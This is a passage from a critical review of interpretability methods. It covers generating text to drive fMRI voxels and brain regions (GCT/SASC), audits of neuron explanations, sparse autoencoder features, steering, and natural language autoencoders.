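They also looked at other voxels in the same brain that had the same explanation as a target voxel but hadn't supplied the n-grams for its paragraph. These voxels responded too, but less strongly, with an average driving score of 0.14 compared with 0.19 for the targets. The researchers attribute the difference to the n-grams, which specify a subject in more detail than the explanation does. On that reading, about three-quarters of the effect carries over to voxels that share only the explanation. But two voxels with the same explanation probably share many of their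 top n-grams, since the explanation summarizes them, so the carpenter's "fifty feet" would excite both. Groups of voxels with similar encoding models also responded to the paragraphs, but less reliably than the targets.

Two more kinds of paragraph would settle whether the voxel responds to what the explanation describes or to the key n-grams. One would express the explanation without any of the key n-grams, and the other would use the n-grams in passages about something else. If the voxel responded to the first kind and not the second, the explanation would account for its response better than the n-grams. Both tests would require more scanner time, which is expensive, but no new technology.

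Even if the phrase caused the rise in response, it may be too narrow an explanation. An early version of the GCT paper discusses the voxel explained as "birthdays", whose response rose by 0.26 during its driving paragraphs. Antonello and colleagues doubted that the cortex has an area for birthdays and thought the voxel more likely to respond to something broader, such as social gatherings. The driving paragraphs can't distinguish these explanations, because every birthday party is a social gathering. SASC's score has the same bias toward narrow explanations, and testing in a brain instead of on a computer doesn't remove it.

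### Driving a response without an explanation

Antonello and colleagues tried several ways of using the encoding model directly to produce a strong response, without first reducing it to a two-word phrase. All of them did worse than GCT.

The most direct method was steering, which alters a language model's internal numbers as it writes. The researchers fitted new encoding models to the internal numbers of LLaMA-3 70B, a larger and more recent model. Before each new token, they pushed those numbers in the direction that the encoding model's weights associate with a higher brain response. A weak push has little effect on the text. A stronger push produces text for which the encoding model predicts a higher response, but if the push is too strong, the text becomes incoherent and the language model repeats a single token.

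The researchers tried 40 steering strengths, with eight brain regions as targets, and scored the text with the LLaMA-based encoding model from the main experiment. For S02, the best strengths significantly increased the predicted response. For S03, steering failed because the text relied on peculiarities of LLaMA-3 that didn't carry over to the scoring model. Steering whole stories was harder than steering single paragraphs. Having GPT-5 write the end of each paragraph made the stories less repetitive, but they still scored much lower than GCT's. All these scores are model predictions, so it is unknown whether steered text would do better or worse in an actual brain.

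Another attempt, which was tested in the scanner, aimed to produce a checkerboard pattern of high and low responses across a patch of prefrontal cortex. The team chose this pattern because it is complicated and doesn't correspond to any topic. They used a language decoder, a program that normally reconstructs what a person is hearing from their brain responses, to generate words that would produce the pattern. They then used ChatGPT to make the output more coherent. The resulting stories are still confusing. A letter needs an address "to be posted but not mailed", and the narrator's age changes from one sentence to the next. S02's brain did not consistently produce the checkerboard, and the encoding model predicted responses to these stories much less accurately than responses to GCT's stories.

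Tuckute and colleagues had a similar problem when they edited random sentences step by step toward a desired prediction instead of searching for real ones. The edited sentences raised the language network's response by 57% but failed to lower it, probably because many had turned into lists of words, which were absent from the data used to fit the encoding model. Direct optimization tends to produce such unfamiliar text. Generating text from a short explanation helps avoid this, because whatever GPT-4 writes from "food preparation" will at least be ordinary prose.

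One attempt to produce the checkerboard appeared to succeed. The researchers took an existing story that produced varied responses in the chosen patch and added up the response images, giving more weight to those that resembled the target. The sum had a correlation of 0.67 with the checkerboard. The GCT paper says in one place that the weights came from the predicted resemblance, and in another that they came from the resemblance of the responses themselves. The second method would be circular, because even images of pure noise would add up to something like a checkerboard if they were weighted by their resemblance to it.

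### Two explanations for one voxel

The main experiment tested one explanation per voxel, which can't show whether the voxel also responds to something else. A smaller experiment tested two explanations per voxel. For S02, both came from SASC, which had found two distinct themes when summarizing the voxel's top n-grams. For S03, each came from a different encoding model. Each story had two paragraphs for each of eight voxels, and each person read two stories.

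For most voxels, only one of the two explanations raised the response. In the main experiment, 80% of explanations had a positive driving score. If a voxel's two explanations had succeeded independently at that rate, both would have raised the response for about 65% of voxels. The second explanations were therefore clearly worse than those in the main experiment.

These voxels may respond to more than one thing, since the test using yes-or-no questions suggests that one question is often not enough to predict a voxel's response. Antonello and colleagues blame SASC's reliance on the top n-grams, and they have a point. Two themes from one short list may be two attempts to describe the same thing, in which case the weaker attempt fails in the scanner.

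S03's failures need a different reason, because there the second explanation came from a separate model with its own ranking. When two models of one voxel lead to different explanations, one of them may be wrong, or the voxel may respond to two topics and each model may capture one of them better. Disagreement between models lowers a voxel's stability score, and the scan results mostly support treating it as a warning. But by keeping only the most stable voxels, GCT may screen out some of the polysemantic ones before anyone tests them.

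## Testing explanations of brain regions

Most theories about language in the brain concern regions of interest (ROIs), patches of cortex that contain many voxels but that researchers treat as single areas. Antonello and colleagues therefore also applied GCT to regions. They started with regions whose preferences earlier studies had established, then tried to distinguish similar regions and find new regions.

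### Averaging a region's voxels

To turn a region into a text module, GCT averages the predictions for all of its voxels. For a region with n voxels, each with an encoding model fᵥ:

f_region(text) = (1/n) × Σ fᵥ(text)

For regions, the researchers also averaged the LLaMA and OPT models, whereas for single voxels they explained only the LLaMA model. The rest of the method is the same. Separate scans, called localizers, determined which voxels belonged to each region. A localizer for a place area, for example, finds voxels that respond more to pictures of scenes than of objects. The region boundaries therefore don't depend on the stories.

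Averaging responses across a region's voxels reduces noise, but the resulting explanation may not fit any of them well. Suppose every voxel in a region responds at 0.6 to conversations, but half respond at 1.0 to faces and 0 to tools, while the other half respond at 1.0 to tools and 0 to faces. The region's average response is 0.6 to conversations and 0.5 to both faces and tools. SASC would explain the region as "conversations", although every voxel responds more to faces or tools.

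### Eight known regions

Antonello and colleagues tested eight brain regions in S02. Because so many of the explanations involved locations, they told GPT-4 to leave certain things out of most paragraphs to keep the paragraphs distinct.

| Region | Explanation | Excluded from its paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Extrastriate body area | Body parts | All locations |
| Occipital face area | Personal growth and reflection | All locations |
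| Posterior superior temporal sulcus | Verbal interactions | All locations |
| Intraparietal sulcus | Descriptive elements of scenes or objects | All locations |
| Superior ventral premotor area | Time and numbers | All locations |
| Parahippocampal place area (PPA) | Scenes and settings | Names of specific places |
| Occipital place area (OPA) | Direction and location descriptions | Names of specific places |
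| Retrosplenial cortex (RSC) | Travel and location names | Nothing |

All eight regions responded more to their own paragraphs than to the baseline (p < 0.05 for each, after correction for multiple tests). RSC had one of the stronger effects. The exclusions may have strengthened it, because only RSC's paragraphs could mention names like "New York". They probably strengthened the effect somewhat in all three place areas, since the paragraphs for the other five regions were supposed to contain no locations and so provided a low baseline.

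The GCT paper says the explanations match earlier findings well. That is true of "body parts" for the body area and of the three explanations for the place areas, which all concern places. These are good results for a method that received no information about what the regions were known for.

"Personal growth and reflection" is a strange explanation for an area known for responding to faces, and "time and numbers" has no obvious connection to a premotor area, which normally helps plan movements. Both regions still passed the test. A paragraph about personal growth mentions people often, so the face area may have responded to the people, or the phrase may be a compromise between voxels with different preferences. A region can pass because its paragraph excites it more than the other paragraphs do, even if the explanation misses its main function.

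Several of these regions are visual areas, so their explanations describe which kinds of language engage them rather than their main function. Wolna, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *The Extended Language Network*, point out that a vivid description of a face or a scene can activate visual areas specialized for faces or scenes. They argue that this doesn't make such an area a language region, because pictures activate it too.

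Antonello and colleagues also mapped how strongly each voxel responded to its region's paragraphs, and found that parts of some regions responded much more than the rest. A phrase for the whole region may therefore describe only some of its voxels.

### Telling the place areas apart

The paragraphs written for each of the three place areas raised the responses of the other two as well. To find out what distinguishes the areas, Antonello and colleagues looked for text that would excite one of them while suppressing the other two. This requires only a different text module. For RSC, it is:

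f_RSC-only(text) = f_RSC(text) − ½ × (f_PPA(text) + f_OPA(text))

An n-gram now ranks highly only if the models predict a higher response in RSC than in the other two areas. SASC summarizes the top n-grams as before, and GPT-4 writes new stories for another scanning session. The table shows the results for S02.

| Area | Original explanation | Explanation of the difference | Did the new text favor this area? |
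|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | Travel and location names | Location names | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| PPA | Scenes and settings | Unappetizing foods | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| OPA | Direction and location descriptions | Spatial positioning and directions | No, all three areas responded |

In S03, the method separated all three areas. Four of the six explanations, counting both the original ones and those for the differences, were the same in the two people.

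The RSC result is the most convincing. The explanation no longer included travel, which suggests that all three areas respond to travel while RSC responds more to place names. Place names and directions usually occur together in ordinary stories, so it would be hard to separate them without writing text for the purpose. But the separation may have been less complete than the GCT paper suggests. The main text says the RSC stories exclude directions, but the published list of prompts has no such instruction for RSC. It only excludes place names from the paragraphs for the other areas.

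"Unappetizing foods" is harder to interpret. It describes how PPA's predicted response differs from the other regions', and probably little else about what PPA does. The module gives a high score to any text that raises PPA's predicted response above the others', even if PPA responds far more strongly to scenes. PPA may have received this explanation because, as the localizer defined it, it includes a few voxels that respond to food. GCT found a response to descriptions of food elsewhere on the underside of the brain, near a face area. If such voxels are the reason, the response to unappetizing foods should come from one part of PPA, which a map of the individual voxels could show.

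Microsoft Research goes further than the paper in its account of this experiment. It states that GCT separated all three areas, which happened in only one of the two people, and describes them as "long thought interchangeable", which researchers did not generally believe. *Scene-Selectivity and Retinotopy in Medial Parietal Cortex* (2016) had already described a proposed division of labor, with OPA and PPA more involved in the visual representation of scenes and in landmarks, and RSC in spatial memory and navigation.

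A more recent version of the proposal appears in *Representation of navigational affordances and ego-motion in the occipital place area* (2025). On this view, PPA recognizes what kind of place a scene shows, OPA guides movement through the visible surroundings, and RSC supports navigation from memory, such as finding a hotel six blocks away. The areas also seem to mature at different ages. *Sensitivity to length and angle information develops early in PPA* (2026) found that this sensitivity develops early in PPA but late in OPA.

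GCT's explanations fit parts of this proposal. "Location names" suits RSC because a reader has to recall a named place, and "spatial positioning and directions" suits OPA. For PPA, the original explanation, "scenes and settings", fits much better than the explanation of the difference. GCT adds evidence, from only two people, that some of the differences extend to written language.

### Searching prefrontal cortex

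Antonello and colleagues next looked for regions that nobody had defined in advance. They chose prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes, because earlier work suggested that it contains many small specialized areas. Studies that average data across people can easily miss such areas because their positions differ from person to person. S01 could not return to the lab for this experiment, so only S02 and S03 took part.

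The researchers laid a grid of circular patches over prefrontal cortex and ran SASC on each one. They kept the patches with a stability score of at least 0.6, meaning the LLaMA and OPT models largely agreed about which n-grams excite each patch. A keyword search then grouped the explanations into four common categories, and GPT-4 wrote stories for those categories.

| | S02 | S03 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate patches | 582 | 535 |
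| Stable patches | 73 | 128 |
| Patches with a significant response | 47 | 21 |
| Share of stable patches | 64% | 16% |

Patches for "recognition" respond when one person notices another, as in "the guard spotted us". They lie on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, near Brodmann area 9, one of the numbered divisions of the cortex. Patches for dialogue respond to words such as "said" and "told". They lie on the right side of the brain, opposite Broca's area, a left frontal region involved in producing speech. Patches for times, such as "one o'clock", lie near Brodmann area 46. Measurements such as "fifty feet" produce similar responses.

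The significance test allows for about 5% false positives among the successes, or about two patches in S02 and one in S03. Most of the 68 successful patches therefore probably did respond more to their paragraphs. But they are not 68 separate discoveries, because there were only four categories of text and the patches overlap heavily. The patches average 1,019 voxels, so S02's 582 candidates contain nearly 600,000 voxels counting overlaps, while a person has only about 90,000 in and around the entire cortex. One responsive area could easily account for a dozen successful patches.

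The same figure makes it hard to see why the GCT paper calls the patches "micro" regions. 1,019 voxels measuring 2.6 mm on a side fill about 18 cubic centimeters. According to Wolna and colleagues, the five core language regions on the left side of the brain together fill about 15 cubic centimeters in an average person. Perhaps the 1,019 units are smaller than scan voxels, such as points on a computer model of the cortical surface.

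S03 had more stable patches than S02 but less than half as many successes, and this difference is unexplained. Head movement can't be the reason if S03 kept as still as in the single-voxel experiment, where the two people moved by nearly the same amount. S03's encoding models weren't worse overall either, since their mean test correlation was slightly higher than S02's (0.17 against 0.15).

The stability score may be less informative for patches than for voxels. Averaging over hundreds of voxels cancels many of the quirks of individual models, so the LLaMA and OPT averages may agree even where neither describes the brain well. Both models could also have learned the same mistake from the stories. Single voxels with higher stability scores tended to have higher driving scores, but S03's results show that a high stability score doesn't guarantee success.

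Antonello and colleagues report that many of the patches are in consistent locations in the two people, which they take as a sign of a trend in the population. They don't report how much overlap chance would produce. Two people is also a very small sample. If only 22% of people had a given patch, two people chosen at random would both have it about 5% of the time, so finding it in both can't rule out that most people lack it.

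*Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs* (2026) examined the outer surface of prefrontal cortex in ten people. In four of them, areas belonging to the language network appeared inside territory that group averages assign to a different network. The other six had no comparable areas, even when the researchers looked for a response in the same location. GCT fits a separate model to each person, which is a good way to find such areas, but establishing how common they are takes many more people.

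The topics may also be broader or simpler than their labels. Times and measurements both involve number words, and Antonello and colleagues suggest that the right prefrontal cortex has a network for processing numbers. A patch that responded to any number word would pass the test for either label. Microsoft Research describes the patches as previously unmapped and tuned to distinctions that nobody had looked for. The GCT paper more cautiously connects the number patches to earlier research on calculation, and the recognition patches to research on how people reason about what others are thinking.

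### Are the language regions alike?

A single text that excites one region and not another is enough to show that the two regions differ. Showing that they respond to the same things is much harder, because it means showing that no such text exists. Antonello and colleagues suggest using GCT to search for one. They argue that a failed search is evidence that the regions are alike, provided they can be confident that it would have found such a text if one existed.

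They tried this on the language network, whose regions some researchers claim are functionally indistinguishable. They used an established localizer to find five language regions in each of two people. The usual localizer, which Wolna and colleagues gave to 772 people, compares reading sentences with reading lists of made-up words. They then used GCT to look for text that would raise one region's response above the average of the other four. None of the stories drove one region while suppressing the average of the others, but an appendix describes the scores as "generally not very positive", so there may be small differences.

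The researchers also compared the regions' response profiles, which list each region's driving scores for the different explanations. They used cosine similarity, which measures how closely two profiles point in the same direction. On average, pairs of language regions were more alike than 94% of random pairs of similar-sized regions in S02 and 99% in S03.

This comparison is less demanding than it looks because the localizer selects regions that respond well to language, while random regions include some that barely respond to it. An unresponsive region's profile is mostly noise, so it won't resemble other regions' profiles. A fairer comparison would use random pairs that respond to language equally well. The profiles also differed greatly between S02 and S03, so the results don't provide a single description of what the network responds to.

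The failed search is more interesting, but it supports similarity only if four things are true:

1. If the regions differ, their encoding models differ too.
2. SASC can express the difference in a short phrase.
3. GPT-4 can write stories that bring out the difference.
4. The scans are precise enough to detect the effect.

The encoding models might not differ, because fMRI is slow and each voxel mixes signals from many neurons. Regev, Casto and colleagues (2024), in *Neural populations in the language network differ*, avoided much of this problem by recording from electrodes inside the skulls of 22 people with epilepsy. In the first six people, who read sentences, scrambled word lists and made-up words, they found three groups of neurons whose responses depend on different amounts of preceding text, averaging about one, four and six words. The one-word and six-word groups appeared again in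 the other 16 people, but the four-word group did so only partly.

The groups are interleaved, so neighboring electrodes often belong to different groups, and averaging over a whole region would hide most of the difference between groups. *No evidence for differences among language regions in their temporal receptive windows* (Blank and Fedorenko, 2020) had found no evidence that regions differ in how much preceding text matters.

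Regev and colleagues' findings partly support the GCT result, since interleaving would make the regions similar on average. But Antonello and colleagues' conclusion that the network is functionally homogeneous is too strong if its neurons differ in this way. The regions may not match perfectly even on average, because the one-word group was more common toward the back of the brain.

SASC could probably describe the difference only if it were a difference in topic. GCT's n-grams have at most three words, so they can't distinguish neurons that respond to four words of context from neurons that respond to six. Differences in grammar or in the handling of unexpected words would be hard to detect for the same reason. A short phrase is also a much better description of a region that responds to food than of one that responds to how words combine.

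GCT stories might not reveal that one region responds more than the others to difficult grammar. GPT-4's paragraphs vary in topic, but they are all ordinary, coherent prose, so every paragraph might produce much the same response in that region. Tuckute and colleagues found that the sentences that most strongly activated the language network were often odd or ungrammatical, and a GCT story contains few such sentences.

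Comparing each region with the average of the other four could also weaken an effect. Suppose two of the five regions respond at 1 to some text and the other three at 0. For either responsive region, the average of the other four is 0.25, so the difference is 0.75. If three regions respond, the difference for each of them is only 0.5. Comparing every pair of regions would avoid this loss but would require more stories.

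The place areas help check whether the scans could detect a difference between language regions, because researchers had independent reasons to think the place areas differ. GCT separated them in five of six attempts, counting three areas in each of two people. If it were equally good at separating language regions, it would almost certainly not have failed in all ten searches. But the place areas differ in which topics activate them, the kind of difference GCT finds best. If GCT had only a 10% chance of finding a real difference between language regions, ten independent searches would all fail about 35% of the time.

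In the sixth attempt, GCT failed to separate OPA from its neighbors in S02, although it succeeded in S03 and other research treats OPA as distinct. Someone who had scanned only S02 and trusted the failed search would have wrongly concluded that OPA is not distinct from its neighbors.

The search is therefore reasonable evidence that the five regions don't differ much in their preferred topics, at least in these two people. It is weak evidence about whether they respond differently to grammar, timing or anything else besides topic. A better test would include stories that vary in those respects and estimate the smallest difference the scans could detect.

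### Maps of the whole cortex

The scanner records the entire brain during every paragraph, so a story written for one voxel or region also shows how the rest of the cortex responds to its topic. Antonello and colleagues averaged the responses over each paragraph to make a map for each explanation. A researcher who already has a hypothesis can skip SASC and get the same kind of map by having GPT-4 write a story about that hypothesis.

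Some of the maps match earlier findings. Text about locations excited all three place areas, and text about food preparation excited a part of visual cortex that earlier studies had linked to pictures of food. The GCT paper presents the food result as the first evidence that this area's preference for food extends to language. The map for "birthdays" doesn't clearly match any earlier finding.

Antonello and colleagues compared these maps with the older word-based encoding model, using only the 10% of voxels that the older model predicted best. The average correlation was modest in S02 (0.25) and not significant in S03 (0.09), but topics varied widely. In S02, the correlation was 0.46 for "measurements" and 0.43 for "laughter", but −0.07 for "death". The correlation for "locations" was higher in S03 (0.53) than in S02 (0.27), even though S03 read fewer stories. Some explanations also matched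 their words only loosely. In S02, both "locations" and "directions" had to be compared with the word "place", so a low correlation may reflect a poor match between the topics rather than a bad map.

A further experiment tried to separate topics that usually appear together. Stories about relationships normally contain a lot of dialogue and introspection, so a map for relationships could show responses to any of the three. The researchers asked GPT-4 for text that mentioned relationships but left out the other two, and made similar exclusions for related topics. The resulting maps differed more from one another than the topics' overlap in ordinary text would suggest, and they looked fairly consistent between people, but so far the maps have only been compared by eye. Excluding the accompanying topics is the right way to separate them, and it could also test whether a voxel responds to cooking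 or to family.

### Commentary and replication

There has been little outside commentary on the region findings. Two of the GCT paper's authors, Chandan Singh and Jianfeng Gao, wrote the June 2026 Microsoft Research post, so it is not an independent assessment. *Microsoft's AI neuroscience writes text to activate regions of your brain* (Wallis, 2026), an opinion piece, presents the work as a possible answer to low-quality AI writing and a way around inefficient language. These points have little bearing on whether the findings are correct.

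No other laboratory appears to have published a replication. The code is public, and the team promised to release the new scans once a journal accepted the paper, which *Nature Neuroscience* has now done. Checking the analysis should be fairly easy once the scans are public. Repeating the experiment would take far more work, because each new participant would have to listen to hours of stories before anyone could fit the encoding models, then return for localizers and for the stories written from the explanations. A replication would be most useful for the prefrontal patches. A new team could fix the four topics and their expected locations in advance, then count how many people respond in the same places.

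## Whether a network uses the concept its unit is said to detect

Paragraphs about food preparation caused a voxel in S02's brain to respond more strongly. S02 may have needed that patch of cortex to understand them, or the patch may have become active as a by-product. An explanation can support the claim that a certain kind of text makes a module respond, and also the claim that the module's response affects what the system does next. SASC and GCT test only the first claim, because they change the text and never the unit or the voxel.

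### What "causal" means in GCT

Antonello and colleagues call an explanation causally related to brain activity if researchers can use it to write text that changes the response in a specific way. They treat the explanation behind a paragraph as the treatment and the average response as the outcome, like the drug and recovery in a drug trial. They add that this setup may not fully meet the assumptions of the Neyman–Rubin model, a standard framework that defines an effect as the difference between what happened with the treatment and what would have happened without it.

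Two of those assumptions look doubtful here. The framework requires a treatment with one well-defined version, but GPT-4 can write about "food preparation" as a wedding banquet or as one person cooking an omelette. It also assumes that treating one case doesn't affect the outcome of another, but the paragraphs of a story share characters, and the same person encounters them in sequence.

Testing whether the brain uses a voxel's response would require changing the response, and a scanner only records it. Brain damage and magnetic stimulation give some evidence. Antonello and colleagues suggest combining GCT with studies of lesions, and cite earlier work which found that the occipital place area is causally involved in representing boundaries during navigation. But both damage and stimulation affect far more tissue than a single 2.6 mm voxel, and nobody can undo a lesion to repeat the test.

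Networks are much easier to experiment on than brains. A researcher can set one activation to an exact value, rerun the same text with nothing else changed, and repeat this for thousands of texts.

### Interchange interventions

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, the audit of OpenAI's explanations for GPT-2 XL, included such an experiment. Suppose the explanation of a neuron is "years". Given "The year after 2023 is", the network correctly continues with "2024". An interchange intervention then has three steps:

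1. Run a source prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run the base prompt, "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
3. Read the next token.

If the neuron carries the year to the rest of the network, the network should now answer "2001". If it still answers "2024", it isn't relying on this neuron for the year, at least in this task. This test is stricter than switching the neuron off, because damage alone would rarely produce "2001".

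The audit chose six concepts that together cover 27% of OpenAI's explanations, with two tasks for each.

| Concept | Share of explanations | Example task |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | Convert miles to kilometers |
| Verbs | 9% | Put "play" into the past tense |
| Locations | 4% | Name a country's capital |
| Names of people | 1% | Choose the pronoun for "Alice" |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | Name the next day of the week |
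| Plurals | 0.1% | Make a verb agree with "trees" |

GPT-2 XL could already answer every prompt correctly. For each task, the audit ranked neurons by how confidently GPT-4's explanations linked them to the concept, then swapped the activations of the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on up to 100%. It measured how often, across 256 prompt pairs, the network gave the source prompt's answer. One baseline picked neurons at random, and another picked neurons that were highly active on words for the concept and much less active on the other words in the test prompts.

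On most tasks, the neurons chosen through GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as random ones. Numbers were the exception, but even there, neurons chosen by their activations did far better. Swapping all the neurons changed the answers in every task, although in the middle and later layers this required changing several consecutive layers together. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activation best tracked the concept (roughly 1,300 neurons) accounted for 80% of the effect. The audit found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the network's behavior in the expected way.

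The explanations did poorly here, but activations can still be useful evidence. The successful baseline also relied only on how neurons respond to text. It did better because it measured those responses on the task's own prompts, whereas GPT-4 had summarized excerpts from a general corpus, often inaccurately.

The test was also weak for the rarest concepts. Only 0.1% of explanations mention plurals, so on average, even among the top 1% of neurons, most would have explanations that don't mention them. The explanations beat chance on numbers, perhaps because more explanations mention numbers than any other concept.

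Failure on one task doesn't prove an explanation wrong, because two neurons can share the explanation "numerical values" while one detects a number and the other helps compare two numbers. In the audit, one successful task therefore counts as strong evidence for an explanation, and each failed task adds some doubt.

### Are single neurons the wrong unit?

A defender of these explanations could reply that the method is fine but individual neurons are the wrong thing to explain. The audit makes largely the same point. If a concept is spread over many polysemantic neurons, changing one would have little effect even if its explanation were right.

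Sparse autoencoder features are supposed to be better units, and groups of them can have large effects. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, selected features of Gemma 2 that were active in at least 90% of the examples of a task. In one task, the prompt assigns labels to groups of arbitrary words, and the network has to find the right label. Setting nine selected features to zero cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while doing the same to nine random features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. The selected features had a larger effect than the random ones in all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder, although the smallest drop was 4.3 percentage points.

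A feature can matter without having one predictable effect. Hoang and colleagues removed each feature in many contexts and recorded how the network's scores for every possible next token changed. The 10,632 features came from three autoencoders and were all associated with the country a city belongs to. Only 25 pushed the scores in a consistent direction. Features involved in copying would be expected to vary in their effects, because copying "apple" and copying "car" require raising the scores of different words. But features tied to fixed facts also lacked a consistent effect, although one seemed more likely for them.

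Features can also substitute for one another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied three features of a small Qwen model with the labels "philosophy-of-mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos". The model could still write a soup recipe or explain how to change a tire when any one of them was suppressed, but when all three were suppressed, it wrote sentences with placeholders instead of content words.

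Suppressing three features changes the activations more than suppressing one, so Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also tried random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount. A strict detector found placeholder text in 7 of 72 outputs with the three features suppressed and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions. The three features' labels do not suggest a role in writing recipes.

### Whether words are a good medium

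Ordinary language may also be too imprecise to describe what a neuron responds to, according to the audit. One of OpenAI's explanations is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should respond to a question mark. Another, "mentions of pizza and related food items", might include all Italian food or only pizza ingredients. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to". Even "years between 2000 and 2003" doesn't specify whether 2000 and 2003 are included.

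People usually clear up such doubts by asking what the speaker meant, but an automated method supplies only the phrase. This makes the explanation hard to test, because the test text depends on how its writer interprets the phrase. The audit favors using an existing formal language, such as a programming language. It also considers a restricted form of English, but notes that readers would need training, which removes much of the appeal of plain words. The structured descriptions that Boggust and colleagues developed involve a similar trade-off.

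Some explanations are wrong because they name the wrong concept, not because the concept has vague boundaries. One neuron had the explanation "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". When the audit replaced words such as "minor" and "trivial" with their opposites, the neuron still responded about as strongly. Someone who trusted the explanation and altered this neuron to affect talk of small changes might also affect talk of large ones. Writing explanations in a formal language would make this mistake easier to test for but wouldn't prevent it.

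### Describing a unit by its output

Except for the lists of promoted words that Puri and colleagues tried, the descriptions discussed so far cover only the input text. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) also describes how features affect the output. One feature in the paper activates on sentences about business and competition, and amplifying it makes the network write about war. The two facts together, but neither alone, suggest that the feature promotes "war" in phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

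They used two methods to find a feature's output:

- **Vocabulary projection** multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the network uses to score possible next tokens. This gives the tokens that the feature should promote or suppress most, without running the network on any text.
- **Token change** forces the feature to a high value on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most.

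In both cases, a language model turns the list of tokens into a description. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these descriptions with the usual kind, which are based on top-activating text. Their input test resembles SASC's and uses five sentences that match the description and five that don't. But a description passes as long as the matching sentences have the higher average activation.

For the output test, they amplified the feature while the network continued openings such as "I think", and did the same with two random features. A language model had to pick which of the three sets of text matched the feature's description, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

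For autoencoder features in Gemma 2's residual stream, the usual descriptions passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for vocabulary projection and 54.9% for token change. The usual descriptions did better on the input test. Giving the describing model both kinds of evidence improved on the best single method by 6 to 10 percentage points in both tests. Even the best results on the output test were only around 66%, so the judge picked the wrong text about a third of the time.

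A feature's input and output descriptions often differ. Gur-Arieh and colleagues read both for 100 features and found that the two were similar in 41% of cases. In 23% the output description was more general, in another 23% the two together gave a fuller meaning, and in 13% they had no clear relation.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, attribute part of this disagreement to layer depth. Features in early layers mostly detect patterns in the input, while features in late layers mostly promote particular words, and few do both. One early feature in Gemma 2 responds to the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect, and amplifying it strongly made the network repeat "school". Amplifying a late feature that promotes "hair" produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

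Arad and colleagues score a feature's output by amplifying it once on a neutral prompt and measuring how much more likely the tokens it promotes become. Discarding features with low output scores improved steering toward a concept, raising the average on a public benchmark from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. The two- to threefold improvement they claim is relative to lower benchmark scores from an earlier study, so the filter accounts for only part of it. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

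### Predicting what an edit will do

Researchers often pick features to alter because their activation rises and falls with some behavior. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, proved that such evidence generally can't determine what the alteration will do. Let H be the network's activations, F(H) the output of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer, and Δ(H) the edit. For a small edit, the average effect is:

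α(Δ) = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

Here ∇F is the gradient, which gives the slope of the output in every direction. The core of the proof is short:

1. Natural text produces activations that vary in some directions and not in others. Suppose the average edit, ū, points partly in a direction ζ in which they never vary.
2. Add to F a term that is zero at every observed activation but has slope ζ. The new function fits all the observations exactly as well as the old one.
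3. The predicted effect of the edit nevertheless changes by ū · ζ, which can take any value, positive or negative.

Synthetic text like SASC's widens the range of observed activations, but the argument still applies to any edit that produces activations no text can produce.

In a network, the gradient estimates how the output depends on a unit, and computing it takes one backward pass per prompt. Guo and colleagues tested this by switching off single features in four pairs of models and autoencoders. When switching off a feature had an effect, gradients correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a regression on activations. The regression did worse than chance partly because it used activations from only the last token, so it predicted no change for features active only on earlier tokens.

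Ranking features by activation evidence can be misleading, as an example from Gemma 2 shows. Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the network assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Switching off the feature ranked first barely changed this probability, while switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing the results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

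A verbal label can mislead in the same way. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's "AI self-disclaimer" feature is named after text in which a model says it is an AI. Without any edit, 87.5% of the Qwen model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Strongly amplifying the feature reduced this to 0%. At half that strength, the model spoke like a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. The label correctly describes when the feature is active, but wrongly suggests that amplifying it would produce more disclaimers.

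*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) points out that an edit may have the expected effect simply by biasing the network toward an answer, without giving it a value to compute with. The researchers trained models to keep a running record while applying known rules, then altered the internal representation of one recorded value without changing the visible text. The models applied the next rule to the altered value, and when the rule changed, their answers changed to match. This is much stronger evidence that the models use the value than a changed answer alone, but the test requires a task whose correct intermediate steps the researchers know.

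### Turning an explanation back into an activation

A newer method ties each explanation to the network's activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The method explains the whole activation at one token, which is a list of numbers, instead of a single unit. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the descriptions became more informative as the reconstructions improved.

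Researchers can then edit the description and test how the edit affects the network. In the original work, they changed a planned rhyme in one description from "rabbit" to "mouse", rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the network's activation. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) applied the idea to a small Qwen model solving math problems. At 35 points where the model was about to generate text expressing doubt about its work, Vitenko replaced the description's prediction of doubt with a prediction that the solution would continue. Adding the average difference in activation at paragraph breaks cut generated text by 45.8% on a set of school math problems, while accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points.

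The edited words had roughly the effect they suggest, although one edit that should have increased doubt did not. This doesn't show that the rest of the description is accurate. One description quoted a sentence that the model had never written, although the meaning was close. Vitenko also didn't test whether generic handwritten text would have worked as well.

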